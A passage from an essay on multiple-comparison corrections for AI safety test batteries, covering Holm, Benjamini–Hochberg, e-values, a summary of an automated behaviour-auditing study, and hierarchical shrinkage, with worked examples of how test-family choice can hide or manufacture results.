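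Shaffer's procedure matches the resampling methods by using logical relations between the hypotheses. If models A and B differ, C can't be equal to both. So when an evaluator comparing three models in pairs rejects one null hypothesis, at most one of the other two can be true, and the evaluator can test both at the full 5%. This helps with ranking models, but for a battery of separate behaviours the procedure is identical to Holm's, because a failure on honesty implies nothing about weapons.

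Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for samples of at least 30 items and Shaffer for smaller ones. On real benchmark results with only ten items, Romano–Wolf's error rate was 7.8% instead of the intended 5%. For pass/fail data, Arawjo recommends Shaffer for all the comparisons if any model has fewer than five results of the rarer kind. This exception will often apply in safety testing, since a model that fails on 1% of prompts fails only twice in 200. Holm's procedure is therefore the sensible default for most batteries. When confidence intervals should all be right at once, Arawjo recommends widening them by Šidák's formula.

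### Choosing the family

Whoever chooses the size of the family can often choose the result. If someone adds 90 harmless tests with unremarkable p-values to the ten above, Bonferroni's limit falls from 0.005 to 0.0005, and it no longer flags the tests with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. Holm and Hochberg flag nothing either. Adding just three tests is enough to stop Bonferroni from flagging the test with a p-value of 0.004, and adding four is enough to stop Holm.

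Including harmless dimensions in a family can make a dangerous result harder to detect, even if nobody intends it. If all 60 dimensions in Anthropic's audit formed one family, the significance threshold for the biological weapons score would be 0.0008, partly because of harmless dimensions such as warmth. If the family contained only the ten most severe dimensions, the threshold would be 0.005.

Pawitan and Sjölander describe a medical version of the same problem. A study compares a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The strongest result, on a measure of how well patients function in daily life, has a p-value of 0.007. The Bonferroni correction raises this to 0.07, so none of the results is significant. If the researchers had named that measure in advance as their main outcome, it would have needed no correction. If they share only that variable with another group,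 that group can reasonably call the result significant, although the data are the same. Researchers could also avoid the correction by splitting their results into several papers.

Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019) conclude in *Authors' reply to 'Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs'* that standard statistical theory can't distinguish relevant corrections from irrelevant ones. Frane (2020) is less pessimistic, arguing in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* that researchers can choose a family of tests in a principled way even though the choice is partly subjective, as they already do with the sample size and the 5% significance level.

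That seems right, but a developer has more at stake than most researchers. With alarm tests, a developer can make bad results statistically non-significant by enlarging the family of tests. With clearance tests the incentive reverses, because a smaller family makes it easier to claim that a behaviour is safe, and the developer can shrink it by leaving out the tests that went badly. In either case, the family has to be fixed before anyone sees the results.

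A good rule is to form one family for each claim that someone will act on. Genetics has a rough precedent. A study that tests a million genetic variants for a link to one disease uses a p-value threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. Pawitan and Sjölander point out that researchers use the same threshold for each trait, no matter how many traits they study. They rightly call this inconsistent, but it means that adding a trait doesn't make a gene for diabetes harder to detect.

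### Putting severe harms first

The FDA deals with companies that want a positive result, so its guidance is a useful model for AI evaluation. The agency advises companies to specify every endpoint, time point, patient group, dose and analysis in advance, and to sort the endpoints into three categories. Primary endpoints decide whether the trial succeeded. Secondary endpoints can support further claims, usually after success on the primary ones, and the limit on the chance of any false alarm covers both categories together. Exploratory endpoints need no correction because they generally don't support conclusions. The agency also advises keeping the secondary list short, since each addition reduces the chance of proving any one effect.

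An AI developer could treat a few catastrophic risks as primary, other harmful behaviours as secondary, and warmth and humour as exploratory. Some methods of enforcing this order are stricter than others.

The simplest method is to give groups of tests separate error budgets. An evaluator with a total budget of 0.05 could reserve 0.04 for tests of five severe harms and leave 0.01 for everything else. Split equally, the 0.04 gives each of the five tests a threshold of 0.008, so a p-value of 0.004 on one of them raises an alarm even if the battery contains a thousand other tests.

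In a fixed sequence, the evaluator tests the hypotheses in a set order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first one that isn't significant. The FDA illustrates the drawback with an example in which the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has a p-value of 0.001. The second result can't be declared significant because testing stopped at the first.

This strictness is useful for clearance tests. If the developer can't show that the model is safe on biological weapons, it can't claim anything about sycophancy. The same rule would make no sense for alarm tests, because a model that set off no alarm on biological weapons could never set one off for anything later in the list. This limits what evaluators can borrow from the FDA, whose methods are mainly for proving benefits. Its guidance explicitly excludes safety analyses that aren't part of a planned set of formal hypotheses.

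Gatekeeping applies the idea to groups of tests. Under serial gatekeeping, the developer must succeed on every test in the first group, each at the full 5% level, before testing the second group. This all-pass rule lowers power, but the FDA rejects raising the level to 6% or 7% to compensate. Under parallel gatekeeping, one success in the first group is enough to move on to the second, but the first group needs a correction such as Bonferroni.

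Graphical procedures are more flexible. Each hypothesis starts with a share of the 5%, and when the evaluator rejects it, its share moves along arrows to others. Suppose a developer wants to clear a model on weapons, cyberattacks and sycophancy. Weapons and cyberattacks start with 0.025 each, and sycophancy starts with 0. When the evaluator rejects either of the first two, half of its share goes to the other and half to sycophancy. The p-values are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04.

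1. The weapons result of 0.01 is below 0.025, so the evaluator clears the model on weapons. Cyberattacks now has 0.0375 and sycophancy has 0.0125.
2. The cyberattack result of 0.03 is below 0.0375, so the model passes that test too. Its whole share goes to sycophancy, the only hypothesis left, which now has 0.05.
3. The sycophancy result of 0.04 is below 0.05, and the model passes all three.

Holm's procedure would have cleared the model only on weapons, because a p-value of 0.03 is above its second limit of 0.025. The gain comes from giving up any chance of clearing the model on sycophancy alone.

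Holm, Hochberg and these graphs are all based on closed testing. To flag test A in a family of A, B and C, the evaluator has to reject four claims, each at the 5% level: that A is acceptable, that A and B both are, that A and C both are, and that all three are. This controls the FWER because any false alarm requires rejecting the claim that covers exactly the acceptable behaviours. That claim is true, so the chance of rejecting it is at most 5%. Ten tests have 1,023 such combinations, but shortcuts avoid checking them all. Holm's procedure, for example, gives the same result as applying Bonferroni to every combination.

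Closed testing can also support a claim about a group of results. In the cancer study, no single result is significant after Bonferroni correction, but Pawitan and Sjölander report that a closed-testing method gives 95% confidence that at least one of the top three differences is real. A safety team would have good reason to investigate if a test showed that at least one of three behaviours had got worse.

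### Rothman's objection

In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Rothman argued that researchers should not make these corrections at all. Rothman's objections were that corrections reduce false findings only by hiding real ones, and that they rest on a "universal null hypothesis" under which chance is the first explanation for everything. Because nature follows regular laws, Rothman thought, scientists should not be so afraid of false leads that they miss important findings. Perneger, in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998), added that the meaning of a result shouldn't depend on how many other tests someone ran.

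Frane convincingly answers the objection about the universal null hypothesis. Perneger compared Bonferroni to a doctor who learns that some of a patient's 20 laboratory tests are abnormal, but not which ones. That comparison describes weak control, but Bonferroni has strong control, so it identifies which tests are abnormal. The correction is also useful when only some of the null hypotheses are true, because without it, two true ones are enough to nearly double the error rate.

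Frane answers the objection about power by saying that the proper remedy is a larger sample, and that a result which isn't significant can still deserve a follow-up study. This is a good answer when data are cheap, as extra prompts often are, but a weaker one for long, expensive agent tasks.

Rothman's best argument came later, in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (2014), which calls it "absurd" to trade one type of error for the other without estimating how harmful and how frequent each is. Greenland and Hofman (2019) take a similar view in the title of *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* illustrates the point with airport metal detectors, which nobody would want to make less sensitive because the airport had installed more of them.

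The estimate Rothman asks for is easy to make for a battery. For example, a battery might have 40 independent alarm tests of 200 prompts each, with the model exactly at the 2% limit on 39 of the behaviours and at 4% on the other. The Bonferroni correction would then prevent an average of 1.9 false alarms, but lower the chance of catching the real failure from 55% to 11%. It is worthwhile only if missing the failure is less harmful than about four false alarms, which might be true for an irritating tone but surely isn't for help with a weapon.

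The assumptions in this example favour the correction. If the true rate on the 39 acceptable behaviours were 1% instead of 2%, there would be hardly any false alarms to prevent, and correcting would make sense only if a false alarm were more than eleven times as bad as a missed failure. More real failures in the battery would also weaken the case for correcting.

So Rothman is right about severe alarms, but it is better to treat each uncorrected alarm as a lead and check it on new data than to publish it as a finding. In the example, two or three tests will typically raise an alarm. Suppose three do, and the evaluator runs 1,000 new prompts for each, correcting only for those three tests. The follow-up confirms a true rate of 4% about 94% of the time. Together, the two stages catch the failure in about 52% of cases instead of 11%, with an average of fewer than 0.03 false alarms. The follow-ups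 need roughly 2,500 prompts on average, on top of the original 8,000.

For clearance tests, by contrast, the correction guards against the more serious mistake. In the earlier example of a published list of passes, where the model is exactly at the limit on ten of 40 behaviours, Bonferroni cuts the chance of at least one false claim from 40% to at most 1.25%. However, the correction requires a larger sample. To clear a model for a 1% limit, the developer needs 299 items without a failure if there is no correction, and 666 if the correction covers 40 tests.

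## Limiting the share of alarms that are false

An evaluator who will check every alarm on new data can tolerate a few false ones if most are real. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the share of mistakes among the results a researcher announces, instead of the chance of making any mistake.

Suppose an evaluator flags R tests, V of them wrongly. The false discovery proportion is

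FDP = V / max(R, 1),

which is zero if the evaluator flags nothing. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value, the average over many repetitions of the whole battery:

FDR = E[FDP].

If every behaviour is acceptable, every alarm is false, and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise, the FDR is the same or lower. Holm's procedure therefore limits the FDR too, but a procedure that only has to limit the FDR can flag more behaviours.

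### Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one in position i a limit of α × i/m. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flags that test and every test with a smaller p-value. Here are the ten p-values from the previous section, with α at 5%:

| p-value | BH limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit | Procedures that flag it |
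|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | both |
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 | BH |
| 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.0051 | BH |
| 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.0068 | BH |
| 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.0085 | BH |
| 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.0102 | BH |
| 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.0119 | none |
| 0.21 | 0.040 | 0.0137 | none |
| 0.48 | 0.045 | 0.0154 | none |
| 0.73 | 0.050 | 0.0171 | none |

BH flags six tests, where Holm flagged three and Bonferroni two.

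The limits come from an estimate of the share of alarms that are false. If an evaluator flags every p-value up to a cutoff t, at most m × t alarms will be false on average. Dividing m × t by the number of tests flagged gives a cautious estimate of the false share. A cutoff of 0.024 flags six tests, and the estimate is 10 × 0.024/6, or 4%. A cutoff of 0.041 flags seven, and the estimate rises to 5.9%. BH picks the cutoff that flags the most tests while keeping the estimate at or below α.

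Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure (BH) to a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in 421 heart-attack patients. Among 15 comparisons of events after treatment, the trial's investigators had reported lower mortality with a p-value of 0.0095. Bonferroni and Hochberg's procedure keep only three of the 15 results as significant, on allergic reactions and bleeding. BH also keeps the mortality result, because its limit for the fourth-smallest p-value is 0.013.

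The proof in the 1995 paper assumes independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extends it to tests with a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a low p-value on an acceptable behaviour may make low p-values elsewhere more likely, but never less likely. Negative correlations, like the earlier one between harmful answers and needless refusals, violate this condition.

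For tests with any kind of dependence, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure divides every BH limit by

H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m,

which is 2.93 for ten tests and 4.68 for 60. In the example it flags only one test. Holm's procedure, valid under the same conditions, flags more and gives a stronger guarantee, so Benjamini–Yekutieli is a poor choice for a short list. It does better on long lists with many failures: with 60 tests, its limits are looser than Holm's from the sixth-smallest p-value until near the end of the list. The same theorem shows how badly BH can go wrong. Under the worst possible dependence, BH at 5% has an FDR of at most 15% with ten tests and 23% with 60.

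Researchers already use BH on language models. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) reports 60 tests of whether particular kinds of prompt edits are associated with better or worse performance. Eleven were significant at the 5% level without a correction, and two of those survived BH. The paper treats the two as confirmed and some of the other patterns as exploratory. This format would also suit a system card, because the uncorrected results still carry information. At a cutoff of 0.05, 60 tests produce at most three false alarms on average, so the estimated false share among the eleven is about 27%. Most of the eleven are probably real, even though that share is above BH's 5% limit.

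### What an FDR of 5% does not promise

The FDR is an average over repetitions, so the share of alarms that are false in a single report can be far from it. Suppose BH is run at an FDR of 5%, every behaviour in a battery is exactly at its limit, and the tests are independent. In 95% of repetitions BH raises no alarm, and the false share is zero. In the other 5% it raises at least one, and all of them are false. The average is 5%, but no single report has a false share of 5%. Benjamini and Hochberg considered limiting the false share in each report, or the average among reports with at least one alarm. They rejected both as impossible, because in this situation the share is 100% whenever there is an alarm.

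Correlation between scores can concentrate false alarms in fewer reports, with more in each. If the 60 scores in an audit were perfectly correlated and nothing were wrong with the model, BH would flag nothing in 95% of runs and all 60 dimensions in the other 5%. The FDR would still be 5%, but a reader who saw 60 alarms would be unlikely to suspect that they all came from one chance result. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) warn biologists about this kind of problem in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*.

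The probability that a given alarm is false is called the local false discovery rate, and it can differ from 5%. It is higher for the alarms that only just made the list. *The edge of discovery* (2022) repeats Benjamini and Hochberg's original simulations and reports that, in some settings, the flagged result with the largest p-value is false more than 30% of the time, even though BH holds the FDR at 5%.

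A calculation for a large battery gives a similar result. Suppose three-quarters of the behaviours are exactly at their limits, and each real failure shifts its test statistic by three standard errors on average. BH at 5% then has an FDR of 3.75%, but an alarm right at the cutoff has about a 20% chance of being false. In the heart-attack trial, mortality was the most important of the four findings that BH kept, but it was also the closest to the cutoff, so the FDR, as an average, was least informative about it.

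### E-values and the e-BH rule

An e-value is a measure of evidence that can't be negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. An e-value can be understood as the result of a bet in which the evaluator stakes one dollar against the claim that the model is acceptable, at odds that would not make money on average if the claim were true. The e-value is the number of dollars the evaluator ends up with.

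In the 200-prompt test with a limit of 2%, suppose an evaluator bets one dollar that the true rate is 6%. Each harmful answer multiplies the stake by 0.06/0.02 = 3, and each acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, about 0.96. Nine harmful answers out of 200 turn the dollar into about $6.90. If the model is acceptable, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so an e-value of 20 justifies an alarm at the 5% level. Reaching 20 takes ten harmful answers out of 200, while the ordinary p-value needs only eight, so the e-value has somewhat less power.

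In return, e-values are easy to combine. An evaluator can average any e-values, and can multiply those from successive batches of prompts if each new bet is fair given the earlier results. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, point out that a moderate e-value such as 3 is useful to the next experiment, whereas a p-value of 0.1 is hard to reuse if later studies depend on the earlier result.

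The paper also introduces e-BH, a version of BH for e-values. The evaluator sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, writes E₍ₖ₎ for the one in position k, and flags the k* largest, where

k* = max{ k : k × E₍ₖ₎ / m ≥ 1/α }.

With ten tests at the 5% level, a single e-value must be at least 200 to be flagged on its own. Two must each be at least 100, four at least 50, and so on. This procedure is the same as applying BH to 1/E, but the FDR stays at or below α however the e-values depend on each other.

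The proof is short. If e-BH flags R tests, each of them has an e-value of at least m/(αR). Each false alarm adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, and 1/R is at most αE/m for that test. Therefore

FDP ≤ (α/m) × (sum of E over all acceptable behaviours).

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not its terms are related. Each of the m₀ terms has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most αm₀/m. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives the argument in this form. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) adds that individual e-values may have expected values above 1, as long as the expected values for the acceptable behaviours add up to no more than m. The argument doesn't work for ordinary p-values, because the expected value of 1/p is infinite when p is uniformly distributed between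 0 and 1.

This protection covers dependence between tests, but dependence within a test, such as from near-copies of a prompt, can still invalidate an e-value that assumes independent prompts. Wang and Ramdas describe an e-value that is valid however the prompts are related. It is the average of the observations divided by the largest average that the null hypothesis allows. For nine harmful answers out of 200 and a limit of 2%, it is 4.5%/2% = 2.25, which is much weaker evidence than the e-value of 6.9.

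E-BH is also a poor choice for anyone who starts with good p-values. One simple conversion, E = 1/√p − 1, turns the smallest p-value in the table, 0.001, into 30.6. E-BH then flags none of the ten tests. To be flagged alone, a test would need a p-value below about 0.000025. Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that e-BH will typically not beat BH on converted p-values. E-BH makes sense when the dependence between tests is truly complicated, or when the evaluator decides what to test next based on earlier results.

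### When a model chooses the hypotheses

In automated auditing, one model probes another, follows up whatever looks interesting and lists its findings. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies how many such findings are false and how to reduce that number. The paper distinguishes a pattern of behaviour from a single striking example. A pattern has to predict what the model will do on new prompts, so it can serve as a statistical hypothesis. One null hypothesis in the paper is that the model writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time when asked to summarise a famous novel. Rejecting it counts as discovering a behaviour.

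There were two text tasks and three image tasks:

- Find dishes for which a model writes a shorter recipe in English than in French more than 10% of the time.
- Find topics on which a model states contested claims without any hedging words.
- Find conditions that change how often an image model draws orange cats.
- Find activities for which an image model favours right-handed people.
- Find patterns that a model can or can't mirror across a vertical line.

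The researchers first tried five search methods from earlier work, none of which includes a statistical test. They range from asking the target model to describe its own behaviour to using an investigator agent that keeps a research log and adapts its questions. A separate agent checked each finding with 100 new queries. The estimated FDR, averaged over the tasks, was between 0.4 and 0.95, depending on the method. Asking the model about itself was generally the least reliable method on the text tasks. One self-reported weakness of an OpenAI image model was that it would often fail to mirror intricate patterns, but it succeeded on 99 of 100 new attempts.

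These rates also depend heavily on which model does the searching. On the recipe task, one method that looks for edge cases had an FDR of 0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the searcher and 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both on the same target model. The range of 0.4 to 0.95 is therefore a reason to be cautious about unchecked findings, but it doesn't estimate the error rate of any particular audit. The check is also limited because the agent that verified a finding ran on the same model as the agent that proposed it.

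Madras and colleagues then added e-BH to each method, with a target FDR of 0.1. They gave the searcher half the queries and used the other half to test its proposals on new data. This brought the average FDR down to around the target but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Some of that loss must come from halving the search budget rather than from e-BH. On some image tasks the FDR stayed above 0.1, and it reached 0.29 in one case. The researchers suspect that some hypotheses were too vague to test properly.

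Another drawback of e-BH in an open-ended search is that the evaluator must fix the number of tests, or an upper limit on it, before starting. If the limit is 30 and the agent tests only 15 hypotheses, every e-value has to be twice as large as it would with a limit of 15. Using the final count instead would be invalid, because the agent could stop proposing hypotheses after a lucky result and so lower the threshold for that result.

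The paper's new method, DISCO, makes it possible to use the final count. In each round, the agent picks an old hypothesis or proposes a new one. It fixes the statistical test before generating any prompts, then runs a batch of 20 to 50 queries, converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the running product for that hypothesis. The agent stops querying a hypothesis once its product reaches 50 or it has been tested in three rounds. When the budget runs out, DISCO uses e-BH to select which hypotheses to keep.

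The guarantee depends on four assumptions. The rules for closing a hypothesis must be fixed in advance. While choosing what to test, the agent may see only a coarse category for each total, such as "moderate evidence", and never the target model's answers. The p-values must be valid and have a known distribution under the null hypothesis. The target's answer must depend only on the current prompt, which rules out a model that remembers earlier queries. Even then, the form of the guarantee used in the main experiments holds with an average probability of about 97% per run.

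| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no test | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Round-by-round search, e-BH with a fixed limit | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |
| Round-by-round search, no FDR control | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |

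DISCO found about 60% more true patterns than a similar search with a fixed limit, but almost no more on the mirroring task, where each method found about one. The DISCO figures average two variants, one of which let the agent see the answers, potentially weakening the guarantee. On the text tasks, the variant that hid the answers made more true discoveries (8.9 against 5.3), so hiding them did no obvious harm.

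The method in the last row of the table accepts a hypothesis as soon as its running e-value passes 10 and doesn't correct for the number of hypotheses. It did about as well as DISCO, with just as few false findings, so most of the improvement over the investigator agent may come from simply testing each hypothesis on new data rather than from the correction. The correction matters more when real patterns are rare. They were rare in the paper's synthetic experiment, where the uncorrected method exceeded its target FDR and DISCO did not.

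Safety failures are often also rare in the sense that a model produces them on few prompts. On the text tasks, DISCO used at most 60 or 90 prompts on any one hypothesis. A harmful answer that a model gives to 1% of prompts would appear less than once, on average, in a sample of that size. The method is promising for habits such as overconfidence, which appear in a large share of answers, but the experiments provide little evidence about its use for severe, infrequent harm.

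### Does the FDR suit safety?

Limiting the share of alarms that are false suits triage. One of Benjamini and Hochberg's examples is screening chemicals for possible drugs, where researchers want as many candidates as possible but too many false leads would burden the next phase. A safety team that takes a second look at every flagged behaviour is in the same position.

BH improves most on Bonferroni when a model has many problems, and least when it has a single hidden one. In the earlier battery of 40 tests with one real failure, BH is little better than Bonferroni, because the smallest p-value has the same threshold under both. If 20 of the 40 behaviours have a true failure rate of 6% and the other 20 are at the 2% limit, BH catches more than 80% of the failures and Bonferroni catches 54%.

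The usual target of 5% is also hard to justify for severe harms. *The edge of discovery* suggests weighing the loss from each false discovery against the gain from each true one. If ω is the ratio of loss to gain, an alarm is worth pursuing when its chance of being false is below 1/(1 + ω). Suppose a false alarm wastes a day of work, and catching a real weapons failure is worth 20 days. Then ω is 0.05, and any alarm with more than about a 5% chance of being real is worth investigating. A 5% FDR target would discard most of those alarms.

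More basically, the FDR counts all alarms alike. A list with 19 correct alarms about tone and one false alarm about weapons has a false share of 5%, but for a reader who cares only about weapons, every relevant alarm is false. BH's guarantee covers the full list, not a part that someone picks out as important. E-values give the evaluator more freedom to select alarms. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the evaluator may report any set of S tests whose e-values all exceed m/(Sα). With 40 tests and a target FDR of 0.1, each e-value must exceed 20 for a list of 20 alarms, and 100 for a list of just the four severe ones.

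Clear failures on some tests also make BH more likely to flag others. Suppose a weapons test finds nine harmful answers in 200 prompts, for a p-value of 0.02. If nothing else in a battery of 40 tests looks suspicious, the limit is 0.00125 and BH raises no alarm. If the model also clearly fails 16 tests of verbosity and tone, the weapons result ranks seventeenth, its limit rises to 0.021, and BH flags it, even though the evidence about weapons is the same.

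This may be tolerable for alarm tests, since it errs on the side of caution. It is dangerous for clearance tests, because a discovery is then a claim that the model is safe. Suppose there are ten clearance tests, and the weapons test has a p-value of 0.04 while the other nine are far from passing. The limit for weapons is 0.005, so BH doesn't clear the model. If the developer adds 90 tests that any model would pass easily, the limit becomes 0.05 × 91/100 = 0.0455, and BH clears the model on weapons. The share of false claims in the published list may still be low, but the weapons claim could be one of them. For severe harms, safety claims should be tested with a procedure that limits the chance of any false claim, such as Holm's.

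### Weights, separate families and double FDR

One way to favour severe harms is to give each test a weight, with an average weight of 1, and apply BH to the p-values divided by their weights. Suppose the test with a p-value of 0.041 in the table, which BH did not flag, is about weapons. If it has a weight of 3 and the other nine tests have weights of 0.78 each, its adjusted value is 0.014, and BH flags it along with the six tests it flagged before. In other cases, a test with a reduced weight can lose its flag. The evaluator must fix the weights before seeing the results, because otherwise anyone could choose weights that produce the alarm they wanted.

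These weights change which alarms are easy to raise, but a false alarm about weapons still counts the same as one about tone. An evaluator can instead include the weights in the error rate. If weapons count ten times as much as tone, a list with 19 correct clearances on tone and one false clearance on weapons has a weighted false share of 10/29, or 34%, instead of 5%. The weighted share is closer to what readers of safety claims care about, but someone has to justify the weight of ten.

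Dividing tests into separate families requires less precise judgements. Benjamini and Hochberg divided the heart-attack trial's 40 hypotheses into four families by subject, then applied BH to the 15 about events after treatment. A safety team could run BH on severe harms alone, so that tone failures and easy passes don't affect the limits. With only five severe tests, however, the limits start at 0.01, and BH is only slightly less strict than Holm's procedure.

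Drug safety researchers developed a method that uses the groups as evidence. Drug trials record many kinds of adverse events, such as rashes and heart problems, and compare each one between treated and untreated patients. In *Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data*, Mehrotra and Heyse (2004) warn that too many false positives can needlessly complicate the safety profile of a safe drug or vaccine. They propose a method called "double FDR" and illustrate it with three vaccine trials.

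The method sorts adverse events by body system and adjusts the p-values twice, once across the body systems and once within each, and an event must pass both steps. According to the makers of the statistics program JMP, an event gets more weight if related events also differ between patient groups, and less if they don't. The original version needs simulations to set its cutoffs. A later version by Mehrotra and Adewale adjusts three times and needs no simulations.

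The same p-value can therefore be flagged in one group but not in another. Suppose five tests of deception have p-values of 0.004, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2. BH at 5% flags the test with 0.02, because its limit is 0.03. If a test of tone also has a p-value of 0.02 but the other 19 tests in its group have high p-values, its limit is 0.0025 and BH does not flag it.

This is reasonable if the tests in a group measure related behaviour. A model that has become more deceptive will probably show it in several ways, so a cluster of small increases is more convincing than one. But a shared judge that has become harsher on deception would produce the same cluster, and under double FDR the judge's error would count as corroboration. Double FDR also makes an isolated failure harder to flag, such as when a model refuses every weapons request except those about one toxin. A safety team that adopts double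 FDR for most of its battery should keep separate alarms for harms like that.

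## Estimating all the tests together with a hierarchical model

Double FDR lets related tests affect each other's verdicts, but it starts from a separate p-value for each test. A hierarchical model estimates all the true failure rates together. It treats them as draws from a common distribution and estimates the average and spread of that distribution from the battery's results. If most tests have low observed failure rates and one has a high rate, the model's estimate for that test is lower than its observed rate, because some of the excess is probably due to chance.

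### Pulling each estimate towards the average

In the simplest version, test i has an observed failure rate yᵢ, a true rate θᵢ and a sampling error σᵢ, with

yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, σᵢ²) and θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²).

N stands for a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. The average true rate across the battery is μ, and τ measures how much the true rates differ from test to test. The estimate for each test is a weighted mean:

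θ̂ᵢ = w × yᵢ + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²).

Statisticians call the pull towards the average shrinkage, and it is strongest for the noisiest tests. The method is also called partial pooling, because it lies between estimating each test's rate separately (w = 1) and giving all the tests the same rate (w = 0).

Suppose an AI model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 prompts in one category. The observed rate is 10%, with a standard error of 3 points. If the average rate over the battery is 2% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, then the weight w on the observed rate is 4/13, or 0.31, and the estimate is about 4.5%.

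Shrinking the estimate this way is often right. In a battery of 40 such tests, the highest observed rate would average 9.8%, but the true rate behind it would average only 4.4%, so an evaluator who reports the worst result without shrinking it will usually exaggerate. But if this category's true rate is 10%, the formula's estimate will typically be less than half of that. More data reduces the problem. With 400 prompts, the sampling error is 1.5 points, and an observed 10% gives an estimate of 7.1%.

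The normal formula also shrinks counts of rare failures too much. A sampling error of 3 points is correct if the true rate is 10%, but at a true rate of 2% the error is only 1.4 points, so 10 failures in 100 prompts are much harder to explain as bad luck. A beta distribution handles this better, and it only allows rates between 0% and 100%. A beta distribution with the same mean and spread works like having already seen about one failure in 48 prompts. Adding the 10 failures in 100 prompts gives roughly 11 in 148, or 7.4%. For safety data, this choice of distribution can matter more than the choice of correction procedure.

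### Protecting real failures

A mixture distribution allows for two kinds of test. Suppose 95% of true rates have a spread of 2 points around the average and the other 5% have a spread of 10. With the same sampling error as before, an observed rate of 10% still shrinks to 5.1%, but an observed rate of 20% shrinks only to 18.5%, compared with 7.5% under the single normal distribution. Heavy-tailed distributions, which give extreme values more probability, also shrink very high failure rates much less than moderate ones.

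Grouping tests by kind of harm changes the average that each estimate moves towards. If the tests of dangerous misuse average 6%, with the same spread, the observed 10% shrinks to 7.2%. If the rest of the group averages 0.2%, the observed 10% shrinks to 3.2%. As with double FDR, grouping helps when failures cluster but hurts when a failure is isolated.

The choice of family matters here too. Adding easy tests to the battery can hide a failure, as it can with Bonferroni, even though the formula doesn't depend directly on the number of tests. Suppose the battery in the example has ten tests and the developer adds 90 that the model never fails. The average falls to 0.2% and the spread to 0.9 points, and the estimate for the bad category drops from 4.5% to about 1%.

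It also helps to report the probability that the true rate exceeds its limit, not just the best estimate. If the limit is 5%, an estimate of 4.5% is below it, but the normal model still gives a 37% chance that the true rate is above it. The beta version gives an 88% chance. For a severe harm, either probability should be enough to trigger a follow-up.

### Does this solve the multiple comparisons problem?

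In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009; journal version 2012), Gelman, Hill and Yajima argue that the multiple comparisons problem can disappear entirely in a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, here the common distribution of true effects, and updates it with the data to produce a posterior distribution.

Part of their argument is that real effects are almost never exactly zero. Researchers should worry less about rejecting a true null hypothesis than about getting an effect's direction or size badly wrong. The other part is that corrections like Bonferroni's widen the intervals but leave the estimates where they were, while a hierarchical model moves the estimates closer together. When two groups with equal sampling errors are compared, the ratio of the difference to its standard error is multiplied by

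1/√(1 + σ²/τ²).

This factor is close to 1 when the groups truly differ a lot and close to 0 when they hardly differ, so the correction is strong only when chance accounts for most of the observed differences.

Their simulation uses a study of test coaching in eight American schools. It generates 1,000 datasets and makes all 28 comparisons between schools in each:

| | Separate estimates, uncorrected | Hierarchical model |
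|---|---|---|
| Significant comparisons, true spread of 5 points | 7% | 0.5% |
| Share of those in the right direction | 63% | 89% |
| Significant comparisons, true spread of 10 points | 12% | 3% |
| Share of those in the right direction | 86% | 96% |

With the smaller spread, at least one comparison was significant in 47% of datasets with separate estimates and in 5% with the hierarchical model, which is roughly the target of a correction for multiple testing. But the hierarchical model had less power. With the larger spread, correct claims fell from about 10% of comparisons to 3%. The simulation doesn't include Holm or any other corrected method, so it can't show which approach loses less power. In a separate example using mathematics scores, which differ a lot between US states, the hierarchical model supported more claims than an FDR correction did.

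Gelman (2016), in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, makes a stronger version of the claim, on the condition that the prior matches the true distribution of effects. In one simulation of a million comparisons, the spread of true effects was half the size of the sampling error. Separate 95% intervals excluded zero 73,774 times, and 14% of those intervals had the wrong sign. The Bayesian intervals excluded zero 62 times, and 3% of those had the wrong sign.

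For a safety team, the loss would far outweigh the benefit, because the number of correct findings would fall from about 63,500 to 60. The 95% cutoff causes most of this loss. When all tests have the same average and sampling error, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so a team that investigates the most probable failures first would look at the same ones as before.

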